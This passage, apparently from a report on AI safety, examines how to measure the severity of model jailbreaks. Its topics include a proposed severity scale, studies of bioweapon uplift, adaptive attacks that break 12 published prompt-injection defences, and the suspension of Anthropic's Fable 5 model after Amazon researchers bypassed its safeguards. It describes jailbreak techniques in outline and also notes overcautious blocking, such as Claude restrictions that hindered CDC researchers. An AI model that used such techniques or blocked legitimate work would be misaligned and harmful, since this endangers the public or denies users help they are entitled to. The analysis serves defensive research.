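The second term, the baseline, includes whatever the attacker could have done with a search engine, a textbook or another model. The paracetamol attack has a severity of almost zero even if it works every time, because anyone can read the packet. Multiplying severity by the success rate gives the average harm an attack adds per attempt. If one attack is more than a hundred times as severe as another, it adds more harm per attempt even if it works only once in a hundred attempts and the other works every time.

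### One wrong sentence or many obstacles

A patient on warfarin asks a chatbot whether she can take the ibuprofen in her cupboard for back pain. If an attacker has tampered with her message and the model tells her it's safe, she can take it within a minute, and that one wrong answer may be enough to injure her.

Someone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon still has nearly all of the work to do after a jailbroken model answers his question. He needs materials, equipment, practical skill, time and luck in avoiding attention. As a hypothetical example, suppose he faces five independent obstacles and has a 10% chance of getting past each. His chance of getting past all five is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If the model's answer raises his chance at one obstacle from 10% to 50%, his overall chance rises to 5 in 100,000.

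He will still almost certainly fail. But if success would kill 50,000 people, the attack adds two expected deaths, more than a bad answer to a single patient could cause. If the model helped equally with a second obstacle, his chance would rise to 25 in 100,000. The severity of a weapons jailbreak therefore depends mostly on how many obstacles text can help overcome, and how much it helps with each.

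CybersecAsia reports that AI industry leaders have signed a letter urging the US Congress to require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Such screening would keep materials hard to get even for someone with perfect instructions.

### A proposed scale

In mid-2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners drafting it. The draft has four criteria and covers only cyber misuse, such as getting a model to write software that breaks into computers.

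| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the technique works on | One target | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort needed to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
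| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted tester | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns expertise in the subject, here computer security, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the answers. If a jailbreak produces many answers and only an expert can tell which ones work, the capability gain score falls, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement he wanted from the model.

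Assessors add up the four scores and convert the total into one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and record the jailbreak as informational.

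The attack success rate contributes only a little to severity. It affects how many retries an attacker needs, which is one consideration under ease of weaponisation.

Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak today would be informational because every security scanner detects the flaw.

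That is sensible for a single jailbreak, but it can understate the combined effect of several. If jailbreaks made five companies' models give the same dangerous help, each company could argue that the jailbreak of its own model added nothing, because the attacker could have used the other four. Every jailbreak would get a low score, even though together they had made the help easy to obtain. Anthropic also has an interest in where the baseline is set. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could reproduce the behaviour that led to the brief suspension of its model Fable 5.

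### Scoring the thalidomide attack

The scale wasn't written for medicine, and its limits become clearer when it is applied there. In Lee and colleagues' test of three leading models, hidden text in a pregnant woman's message led the models to recommend thalidomide in 14 of 15 runs.

Breadth would score high, because the same method also produced bad advice about ginseng and opioids. Ease of weaponisation would probably score in the middle, because the attacker has to write a browser extension and get people to install it, but the model then adapts the advice to each patient without the attacker's help. Discoverability would also score fairly high, since the researchers have published the study.

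Capability gain is hard to score here because telling a pregnant woman to take thalidomide requires no expertise, and the extension may not even need the model to do it. An assessor could reasonably score it zero, and would then have to stop and file the attack as informational. Another might give it a point or two because the model defends the advice when she asks whether it's safe. Neither score would reflect the danger of severe birth defects.

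This happens because the scale compares what the attacker can do with and without the jailbreak. The harm to the patient depends instead on how the attack changes the advice she receives. Without the attack, the models gave her no unsafe recommendation, so the attack harms her greatly even if it adds very little to what the attacker can do.

Severity also depends on whether the patient can follow the advice. Lee and colleagues' clinicians rated the thalidomide scenario as more harmful than the one in which a patient with bleeding is told to take ginseng, which is right if both patients take what the model recommends. But thalidomide normally requires a prescription, so a doctor and a pharmacist would have a chance to intervene, while ginseng is sold in shops. Taking into account how likely each patient is to take the recommended substance, the ginseng attack could be more dangerous.

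The scale also fits the kidney patient badly. Her lie to the renewal assistant gets her no information beyond what is in a textbook, but it does get her a drug, which she couldn't have got from a search engine. Capability gain could cover this if assessors counted access as a capability, but her lie would still score low on breadth because it gets her only one medicine. The scale also doesn't account for the fact that she is the person her lie harms.

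### Published criticism of the scale

Resilient Cyber, a newsletter about computer security, calls the four criteria a solid foundation but objects that they leave out where the model is used. The same jailbreak has very different consequences in a customer-service chatbot and in a system that can operate a company's servers. The newsletter recommends that assessors consider which systems and data the model can reach, what it can do without a person's approval, and what a successful attack would cause. A medical version would need much the same additions, starting with whether the model can issue a drug.

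The objection draws on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and served as a model for Anthropic's draft. Many organisations used the ratings to decide which flaws to repair first, although the ratings don't reflect whether criminals are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is connected to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. It expects most organisations to use jailbreak scores without adding their own context, as they did with CVSS.

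The newsletter also objects to the scale's ownership, because companies that maintain the scale for grading their own products' failures will face doubts about their neutrality. It favours merging the scale with work at an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Its author discloses that he is a founding member of OWASP's competing scoring project, so he has a stake too.

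Adding the scores together also makes the total depend on how widely a jailbreak is known. A jailbreak that gives experts a dangerous new ability gets no points for discoverability while only one trusted tester knows about it. If someone leaks the technique, the score rises, although neither the model nor the technique has changed. An assessor therefore has to date each score and revise it as circumstances change. The power to raise a level helps only if somebody uses it before the leak.

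### The 88% figure for biological weapons

In July 2026, news outlets reported that researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products, had bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to obtain information about biological weapons within five conversational turns. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, put a success rate of 88% in the headline. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises the original Wall Street Journal investigation, describes the same test but gives no rate.

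The 88% appears to come from a different and much broader Cisco study published in May. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) report 6,986 attacks on 15 commercial models, in conversations where the attacker could adapt to each reply. The attacks covered many subjects, including murder, bomb threats and system prompt extraction. The highest success rate was 88.30%, for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. Grok isn't one of the three chatbots named in the July reports.

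| Model | Success rate, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.20% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 7.89% |

The 88.30% can't be a rate for biological weapons alone. Most categories had only five attacks per model, so a model's rate in those categories could be 80% or 100% but nothing in between. Across the 15 models, category rates ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder, so an overall rate is a poor guide to any one category.

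Each attack carried a yes-or-no label for whether it achieved the attacker's objective, as Cisco's testing process defined success. Conley and Chang took these labels from the existing data and did not recheck them. They warn readers not to treat the result as an "absolute ground-truth harm rate". The labels don't show whether an answer was correct, usable or available elsewhere. The study also tested the models without the filters that products add. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Chang says such filters reduce the risk without eliminating it.

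The July reports show that persistent questioning could draw potentially dangerous biological answers from major chatbots. They do not establish how often this happens or how severe the answers are.

### Whether jailbroken answers are correct

An attacker gains little from instructions that don't work. Souly and colleagues had found in 2024 that jailbreaks tended to make models less capable, but few researchers can safely check whether instructions for a weapon are right. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way around this. They trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology, used jailbreaks to get the answers anyway, and marked them against known solutions. The loss of accuracy is the "jailbreak tax":

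tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without it

A drop in accuracy from 80% to 60% is a jailbreak tax of 25%. Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions and consistently found a loss, which was as high as 92%. An attacker using the jailbreak with the 92% loss would have got past the refusal but received almost nothing of value.

More capable models seem to lose much less of their ability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real products. The average jailbreak tax, or loss in performance, was 33.1% for the small model Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting.

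Much of the difference came from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used to disguise the question and the answer. Haiku often failed to decode the text, so it never attempted the biology. Jailbreaks without ciphers, such as role-play, reduced the accuracy of every model above Haiku by less than a tenth. Longer and more elaborate jailbreaks reduced accuracy more, but the strongest automated attack lowered that of Opus 4.6 at its highest setting by only about 2%.

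The severity of an attack depends more on how accurate the jailbroken model remains than on how much accuracy it loses (the jailbreak tax). On every set of questions, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 at its highest setting scored better than the earlier Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. An attacker would therefore do better to jailbreak a stronger model, even if that slightly impairs it, than to use a weaker one that is unimpaired.

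Zhu and colleagues, who all work for Anthropic, advise developers not to count on the tax when they argue that a model is safe. The evidence supports that advice for Claude, but three features of the test probably make the tax look smaller than it would be in practice:

- The researchers asked each question in ten different ways and reported the best-scoring way for each jailbreak and question set. An attacker without an answer key wouldn't know which way that was.
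- Guessing props up multiple-choice scores. With four options, a fall from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%, but measured above the 25% that guessing would earn, the model has lost 36% of its advantage.
- Choosing an option is easier than planning a long piece of work. The tax averaged 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals had to carry out a task in several steps, it averaged 40%.

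The accuracy a model loses under attack helps protect the public from a weapon maker, but it could make an attack on a clinic's chatbot more harmful. Someone trying to make a weapon will fail if the instructions are wrong, whereas a patient will still swallow a wrong dose. The exam framing led MedGemma to invent a dose of warfarin for a six-month-old baby, and the danger lay in the error itself. MedGemma-4B is also far smaller than Opus, and if the pattern in the Claude models holds elsewhere, small medical models will lose the most accuracy under attack.

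### The dispute over public information

Correct answers may still add nothing if the same information is easy to find, which is the main defence that AI companies offer. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts who test chatbots for the companies described alarming answers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. OpenAI said that one example would not "meaningfully increase" anyone's ability to cause harm, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

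The experts' best counterargument is that a chatbot could help a novice even if every fact it gives him is public. A search engine is most useful to people who know what to look for, and a novice often doesn't. A chatbot could select the relevant facts, put them in order and point out what he has overlooked. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said of one exchange, "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it."

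Relman's reaction doesn't measure that help. As an expert, he could recognise a good answer, but a novice might not be able to tell it from a bad one or carry it out. SFist reports that experts still consider significant expertise necessary for a biological attack. A Wall Street Journal report on real ChatGPT users' conversations calls for similar caution. According to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, biology and terrorism experts who reviewed conversations found some answers accurate and simple enough for someone with high-school biology to follow. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* attributes the high-school comparison to OpenAI employees. Neither account describes a test of whether such a person could follow the answers.

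### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which beginners did laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned each person access to either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

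The models ran without safety classifiers, so the group with models was close to the position of an attacker who had bypassed that safeguard without the loss of model performance known as the jailbreak tax.

| | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models gave no visible advantage on the main measure. The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If one more person with a model had finished, the two rates would have been almost equal.

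Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting far more people to finish, 18.8% of those without models and 40.4% of those with them. They calculate that, because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect.

Partial progress was more favourable to the models. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. That group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the planned comparison.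 Like that comparison, it is consistent with no benefit.

The participants' experience suggests why strong test scores didn't lead to finished work. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

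The trial could understate the risk because its models date from mid-2025, and both the models and people's skill at using them have improved since. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. But they also gave participants a working laboratory and its supplies and split the process into separate tasks, which spared them obstacles that a real attacker would face. One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of AI companies that could comment on the design but had no authority over it.

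If a model raised the chance of success by a factor of 2.62, the upper limit, at each of three independent obstacles, the overall chance would rise about eighteenfold (2.62^3). The pooled analysis showed no sign of such compounding. Its estimated effect on completing all three core tasks was only 1.32, though that too is uncertain, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

### Developers' thresholds

Developers have to judge how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards before they have evidence of this kind. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, which ties stronger safeguards to levels of capability. Digital Trends reports that the company treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology and chemistry at its 2025 launch, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm. GPT-5.6, from 2026, has the same designation.

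"High" is therefore partly a precaution. It reflects concern about what a successful attack might unlock and doesn't show that novices have gained a new ability. It also doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, so a model rated High could be harder to jailbreak than one rated below High.

Outsiders find it hard to check how a company reaches such a judgement. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal claimed that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025 even though employees kept finding problematic answers. If that is right, OpenAI then gave a later model in the same family the High designation again.

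Setting the threshold too low has drawbacks too. The Journal also reported that Claude's restrictions had interfered with researchers' work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. An exaggerated estimate of severity can justify safeguards that delay the people trying to contain a disease.

Thresholds and trials that focus on novices may also miss the people best able to use an answer. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported developing biological weapons. Such research can have legitimate purposes, and the cases don't establish that anyone was building a weapon. But a trained scientist already has many of the practical skills that Hong and colleagues' participants lacked, so a correct answer to one difficult question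 could help a scientist much more than a beginner.

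## Why a known attack is hard to patch

A flaw in ordinary software often needs only a small fix. Suppose a renewal service's program skips the check against the permitted list whenever a drug's name contains a hyphen. A programmer can find and correct the faulty line, and the program will then check every hyphenated name.

A jailbreak's unsafe answer comes from the same billions of weights that produce the model's good answers, so the developer has no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can instead train the model to refuse the attack, add a warning to the system prompt or train a classifier to recognise the attack. Any of these will probably stop the wording the developer knows about, but only testing can show how many other wordings it stops.

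Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspects that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is "not currently possible" for anyone. The argument that patching can't fully solve the problem rests on several claims, some much stronger than others. Developers can't list every input an attacker might use, and the dangerous ability stays in the model. Attackers study each new defence and adapt. A block wide enough to stop them also stops legitimate users, and if the weights are public, old copies stay in use.

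### Inputs that nobody can list

Research on fooling image classifiers usually limited the attacker to small changes in the pixels. *Toward Meaningful Progress in Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* (2025) contrasts this with research on language models, where attackers have no such limit. They can rewrite the whole request, put it in another language or spread it over a long conversation.

A known attack on a language model is hard to patch because nobody can write an exact rule for which answers are dangerous. The endless supply of possible inputs doesn't explain the difficulty by itself. The renewal program also accepts endless inputs, but one corrected line handles them all because there is an exact way to check whether a drug is on the list.

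Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter could apply such a rule perfectly. One of their results, about models that write programs, uses Rice's theorem from computer science, which shows that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory.

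Their other main result covers answers of limited length. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to write "yes" in place of "no". A filter that reads only the answers can't determine what a "yes" means. More generally, the proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that the user may know how to undo it, and that the filter has no information about which code is in use. It also assumes that a coded version of a forbidden answer counts as forbidden.

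Now take any answer a that the filter permits and any answer b that it forbids. Some reversible code g turns b into a:

g(b) = a

The filter can't rule out that the user chose this code, so it must also forbid answer a. The same reasoning applies to every permitted answer, so a filter that meets the requirement must permit either every answer or none.

The proof shows that a useful filter will sometimes be wrong, but not how often. It covers only filters that check the answer alone. A filter that also receives the user's instructions might detect the code, and Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't apply to such filters. They did not consider methods that inspect the model's activations. The assumption about the model's skill is also generous, since small models often garble ciphers, but it becomes more realistic as models improve.

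Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that splits a forbidden request into harmless parts, asks for each in a separate conversation and assembles the answers. In the extreme case, a model with only two permitted answers could still spell out a forbidden text, one binary digit at a time. The attacker has to know how the parts fit together, and he may lack that expertise. The attack also yields only text. A renewal service that can reply only "renewed" or "referred to a physician" might in theory leak a recipe over very many requests, but it still couldn't renew a drug that isn't on its list.

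### Rare behaviour that can come back

Experiments such as erasing the refusal direction show that refusal training leaves dangerous abilities in a model. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under their assumptions, a long enough prompt can always bring back behaviour that training makes rare but does not remove.

They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

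P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

The weight α is the share of the bad component before the model has read any prompt. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the new odds of bad to good behaviour:

odds after s = [α / (1 − α)] · [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

To raise these odds, the attacker needs text that the bad component would be much more likely to write than the good one. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence drawn from the bad component raises the logarithm of the odds by more than some fixed amount β on average. The bad component then starts to dominate after about

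n = log(1/α) / β

sentences. The full theorem adds a few more sentences, depending on how closely the attacker wants the model to match the bad component.

As a made-up example, suppose β is 2. The attacker then needs about seven sentences if α is one in a million, and about ten if it is one in a billion. Training that makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer therefore adds only three or four sentences to the attack. Sampling 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one would add about the same. A system prompt that tells the model to behave well helps more if it is longer, because the attack has to grow in proportion to the prompt's length.

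Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 models. They couldn't extract an actual bad component, so they trained a copy of the 13-billion-parameter chat model to behave badly and used its text as the prompt. From the first few sentences, they estimated that the ordinary chat model would start behaving badly after about three, which was roughly what happened. They also found that β was about five times as large for the chat model as for the version without refusal training. They conjecture from this that refusal training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger with a prompt.

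The proof depends on β staying above a fixed level however long the prompt becomes. The experiments measured this for traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, not for dangerous medical or biological answers. The theorem also concerns whether the next sentence is badly behaved, so it doesn't show that a dose or a recipe would be correct. It leaves out classifiers and other safeguards around the model, and it doesn't apply to behaviour with a probability of exactly zero.

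A developer might try to prevent every successful attack by removing the knowledge attackers want from the model, which researchers call unlearning. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists unlearning among the defences that variants of simple, known attacks have repeatedly broken. In medicine, removal would often be a bad idea even if it worked. A model without information about dangerous morphine doses can't warn a nurse who is about to give one. Removal makes more sense for detailed knowledge of how to grow a pathogen, which a clinic's chatbot doesn't need.

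### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work for AI developers, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested the defences against fixed collections of old attacks or generic search programs with small budgets.

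Three of the defences reworded or rearranged the prompt, three trained the model on examples of attacks, and four were classifiers. Two relied on a hidden check, such as a secret word that the model should still be able to repeat unless outside text has taken control of it. Ten of the 12 were tested against prompt injection and only two against jailbreaks, and none of the tests concerned medicine.

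For each defence, the researchers chose the attack that seemed most likely to work. Some attacks used gradients, and others used a model that learned from its failed attempts. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the researchers checked the successes by hand. Against the two jailbreak defences, the attacks succeeded in 98% and 100% of cases. Against one model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

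The table gives prompt-injection results for two models acting as office assistants. The fixed attack is a standard template, while the search could try up to 800 times per task. "Useful work" is the benchmark's score for how many ordinary tasks Gemini completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, useful work | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
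|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% |
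| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack without any added defence, but the search broke it in 75% of cases. A perfect score against known attacks is thus very weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences added no robustness. The Gemini results support this, but the search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 47% of cases with Spotlighting, compared with 75% without it. Results varied a lot between runs, and the researchers expect that a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini's resistance. Until someone tests that, it is fairer to conclude that a few defences may have slowed the attacker on GPT-5 Mini.

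A developer who adds last week's jailbreak to a model's training data is using a method that failed in earlier work on image classifiers. Training on a prepared set of attacks gave little protection against different ones. Researchers got meaningful resistance only when they generated new attacks throughout training, and then only against attacks of the kind they had generated.

### Less time and less access

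One objection is that a real attacker has less time and access than Nasr and colleagues did. They assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it would be to break. When they attacked the classifiers, their search also used each classifier's verdict and confidence score, which a real service could hide.

Time is a weak obstacle for attackers. When the search beat a defence on Gemini, it needed a median of 14 to 46 tries, depending on the defence, and on GPT-5 Mini it needed 38 to 110. A program could send that many messages in an afternoon.

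Participants in the contest didn't know which defences they might face, but at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that also appeared in the automated test. The automated search succeeded in 69% of them. However, in some challenges fewer than one submission in 200 worked. The 100% figure reflects what a crowd can find when there is prize money, and a typical participant would do much worse.

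The argument that attackers have limited access is stronger. Someone who hides instructions in a hospital document may never see the model's answer, so he can't learn from his failures. A patient in the Utah pilot has to confirm her identity, and 40 failed attempts under one name could attract attention. Keeping the defence secret also helps a little. The researchers report that attacks on the open model Llama 3.3, defended by MELON, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked and 95% of the time when he did.

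An attacker may be able to get around these limits by practising the attack elsewhere. If a hospital uses a classifier that anyone can download, he can run his own copy and see every score.

### The price of a wider block

A developer who can't recognise every attack can block more of the requests that resemble one, but the assistant may then do less useful work. With Gemini, PIGuard stopped more of the search attacks than any other classifier, but the assistant's useful work fell from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard hardly affected useful work but did little to stop the search attacks. Protect AI reduced useful work as much as PIGuard did and stopped far fewer attacks.

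Anthropic faced the same choice with Fable 5. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released it on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, which shares the same underlying model. That model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 has classifiers that block risky cybersecurity requests. Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, so their requests often look alike.

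Anthropic therefore gave the classifiers a "safety margin", so they also block requests that are probably harmless. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and clearly harmful ones score above 80. Anthropic could set it to block everything above 50. A jailbreak that lowers a request's score by 20 points would turn an 85 into a 65, which the classifier would still block. The jailbreak would unlock only requests that originally scored between 50 and 70, which are probably harmless. However, the classifier would also block every honest user whose request scores between 50 and 80.

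The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier Anthropic model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

### Amazon's report and the suspension

Researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards despite this margin. They used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Luta Security, whose founder Katie Moussouris read their report, says Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the repairs into scripts that tested them. Anthropic says that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

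On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

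The dispute that followed was mainly about severity. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. In the company's later tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. If those tests are right, the jailbreak scores close to zero for capability gain.

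The opposing case is harder to assess. *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5*, a summary by the news aggregator Feedbagel, says Amazon had reached parts of the model that pose a national security threat, but it gives no technical evidence. According to CyberScoop, Senator Warner questioned whether the government had acted on objective security concerns.

Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had asked Moussouris to review the report, and that she found the bypass easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* describes an open letter against the order.

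The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it seems, because Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The other signatories could still draw on their own work to compare the models, and they wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

### What the patch did

In the two weeks after the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more.

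Moussouris had argued that nobody could "meaningfully" fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was right that defenders would be worse off, but the evidence on whether the fix works is incomplete. The 99% figure is Anthropic's own and covers one known technique. The company gives no result for attackers who adapt to the new classifier, though it says government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

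If Anthropic is right about how severe the jailbreak was, the patch satisfied the government but mainly blocked routine defensive work and probably made few people safer. If the government is right, thousands of hours of testing before the launch missed a serious jailbreak that came to light within three days of it. Either possibility is discouraging for a company that hopes to find every jailbreak in advance.

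A medical service would find a wide margin harder to accept. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8, which can usually help a programmer. A hospice nurse asking for a morphine dose would be blocked too, because her question falls well inside any margin drawn around lethal doses, and she can't use a vague answer from a weaker model.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the suspension the same day. It could do this because the model runs on computers that it or its partners control. A patch can reach every user of a hosted model just as quickly.

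A developer that has published a model's weights cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. It can release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. If a clinic runs its own copy of MedGemma-4B, the exam framing that Buskila tested will keep working until the clinic replaces the model or adds other safeguards.

Many organisations are also slow to update ordinary software, but the owner of a vulnerable server usually wants it fixed. An attacker who has downloaded a model to get dangerous answers wants to keep the flaw, and even if he installed the new version, he could remove its refusals.

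The claim about old copies is therefore true of open-weight models but largely irrelevant to a hosted service. Open models can still make a patch to a hosted chatbot less effective, because blocking information there doesn't protect anyone from a person who can get it from a model on his own computer.

### Whether newer models resist more known attacks

The clearest sign of progress comes from 0DIN, which sells AI security testing and pays researchers who report jailbreaks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the number of attacks from the firm's catalogue that worked on successive Claude models fell from 130 for Opus 4.7 to 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5.

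The last figure is the least certain, and Hall calls it a minimum because the suspension cut the testing short. He doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so readers can't convert the counts into success rates. Fable 5's unusually strict classifiers may account for much of the improvement, but the independent testers found that they also block many honest requests. Hall blames the suspension on a different jailbreak that had spread online, whereas Anthropic and The Next Web trace it to Amazon's report.

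Testing against a catalogue of known attacks also tends to make newer models look safer than they are, because each attack was added after it worked on an existing model, and developers can then train against it. A drop in the number of attacks that succeed shows that developers can stop the attacks they know about. This is useful because many people who try to jailbreak a model only copy what they find online. Nasr and colleagues likewise think that classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

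There is less evidence about attackers who adapt, and it is mixed. In the red-team study of successive Claude models, Fable 5.1 lost most of the resistance that Fable 5 had gained. Retraining a model can change its behaviour anywhere, so it can undo an earlier fix, whereas a corrected line of code stays corrected until somebody edits it.

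## Safeguards beyond the model's own refusal

A company can build a safe product around a model that sometimes gives unsafe answers, if other safeguards stop those answers before anyone acts on them. Nolla's acne app hardly depends on refusal training, because its list of creams and gels is short.

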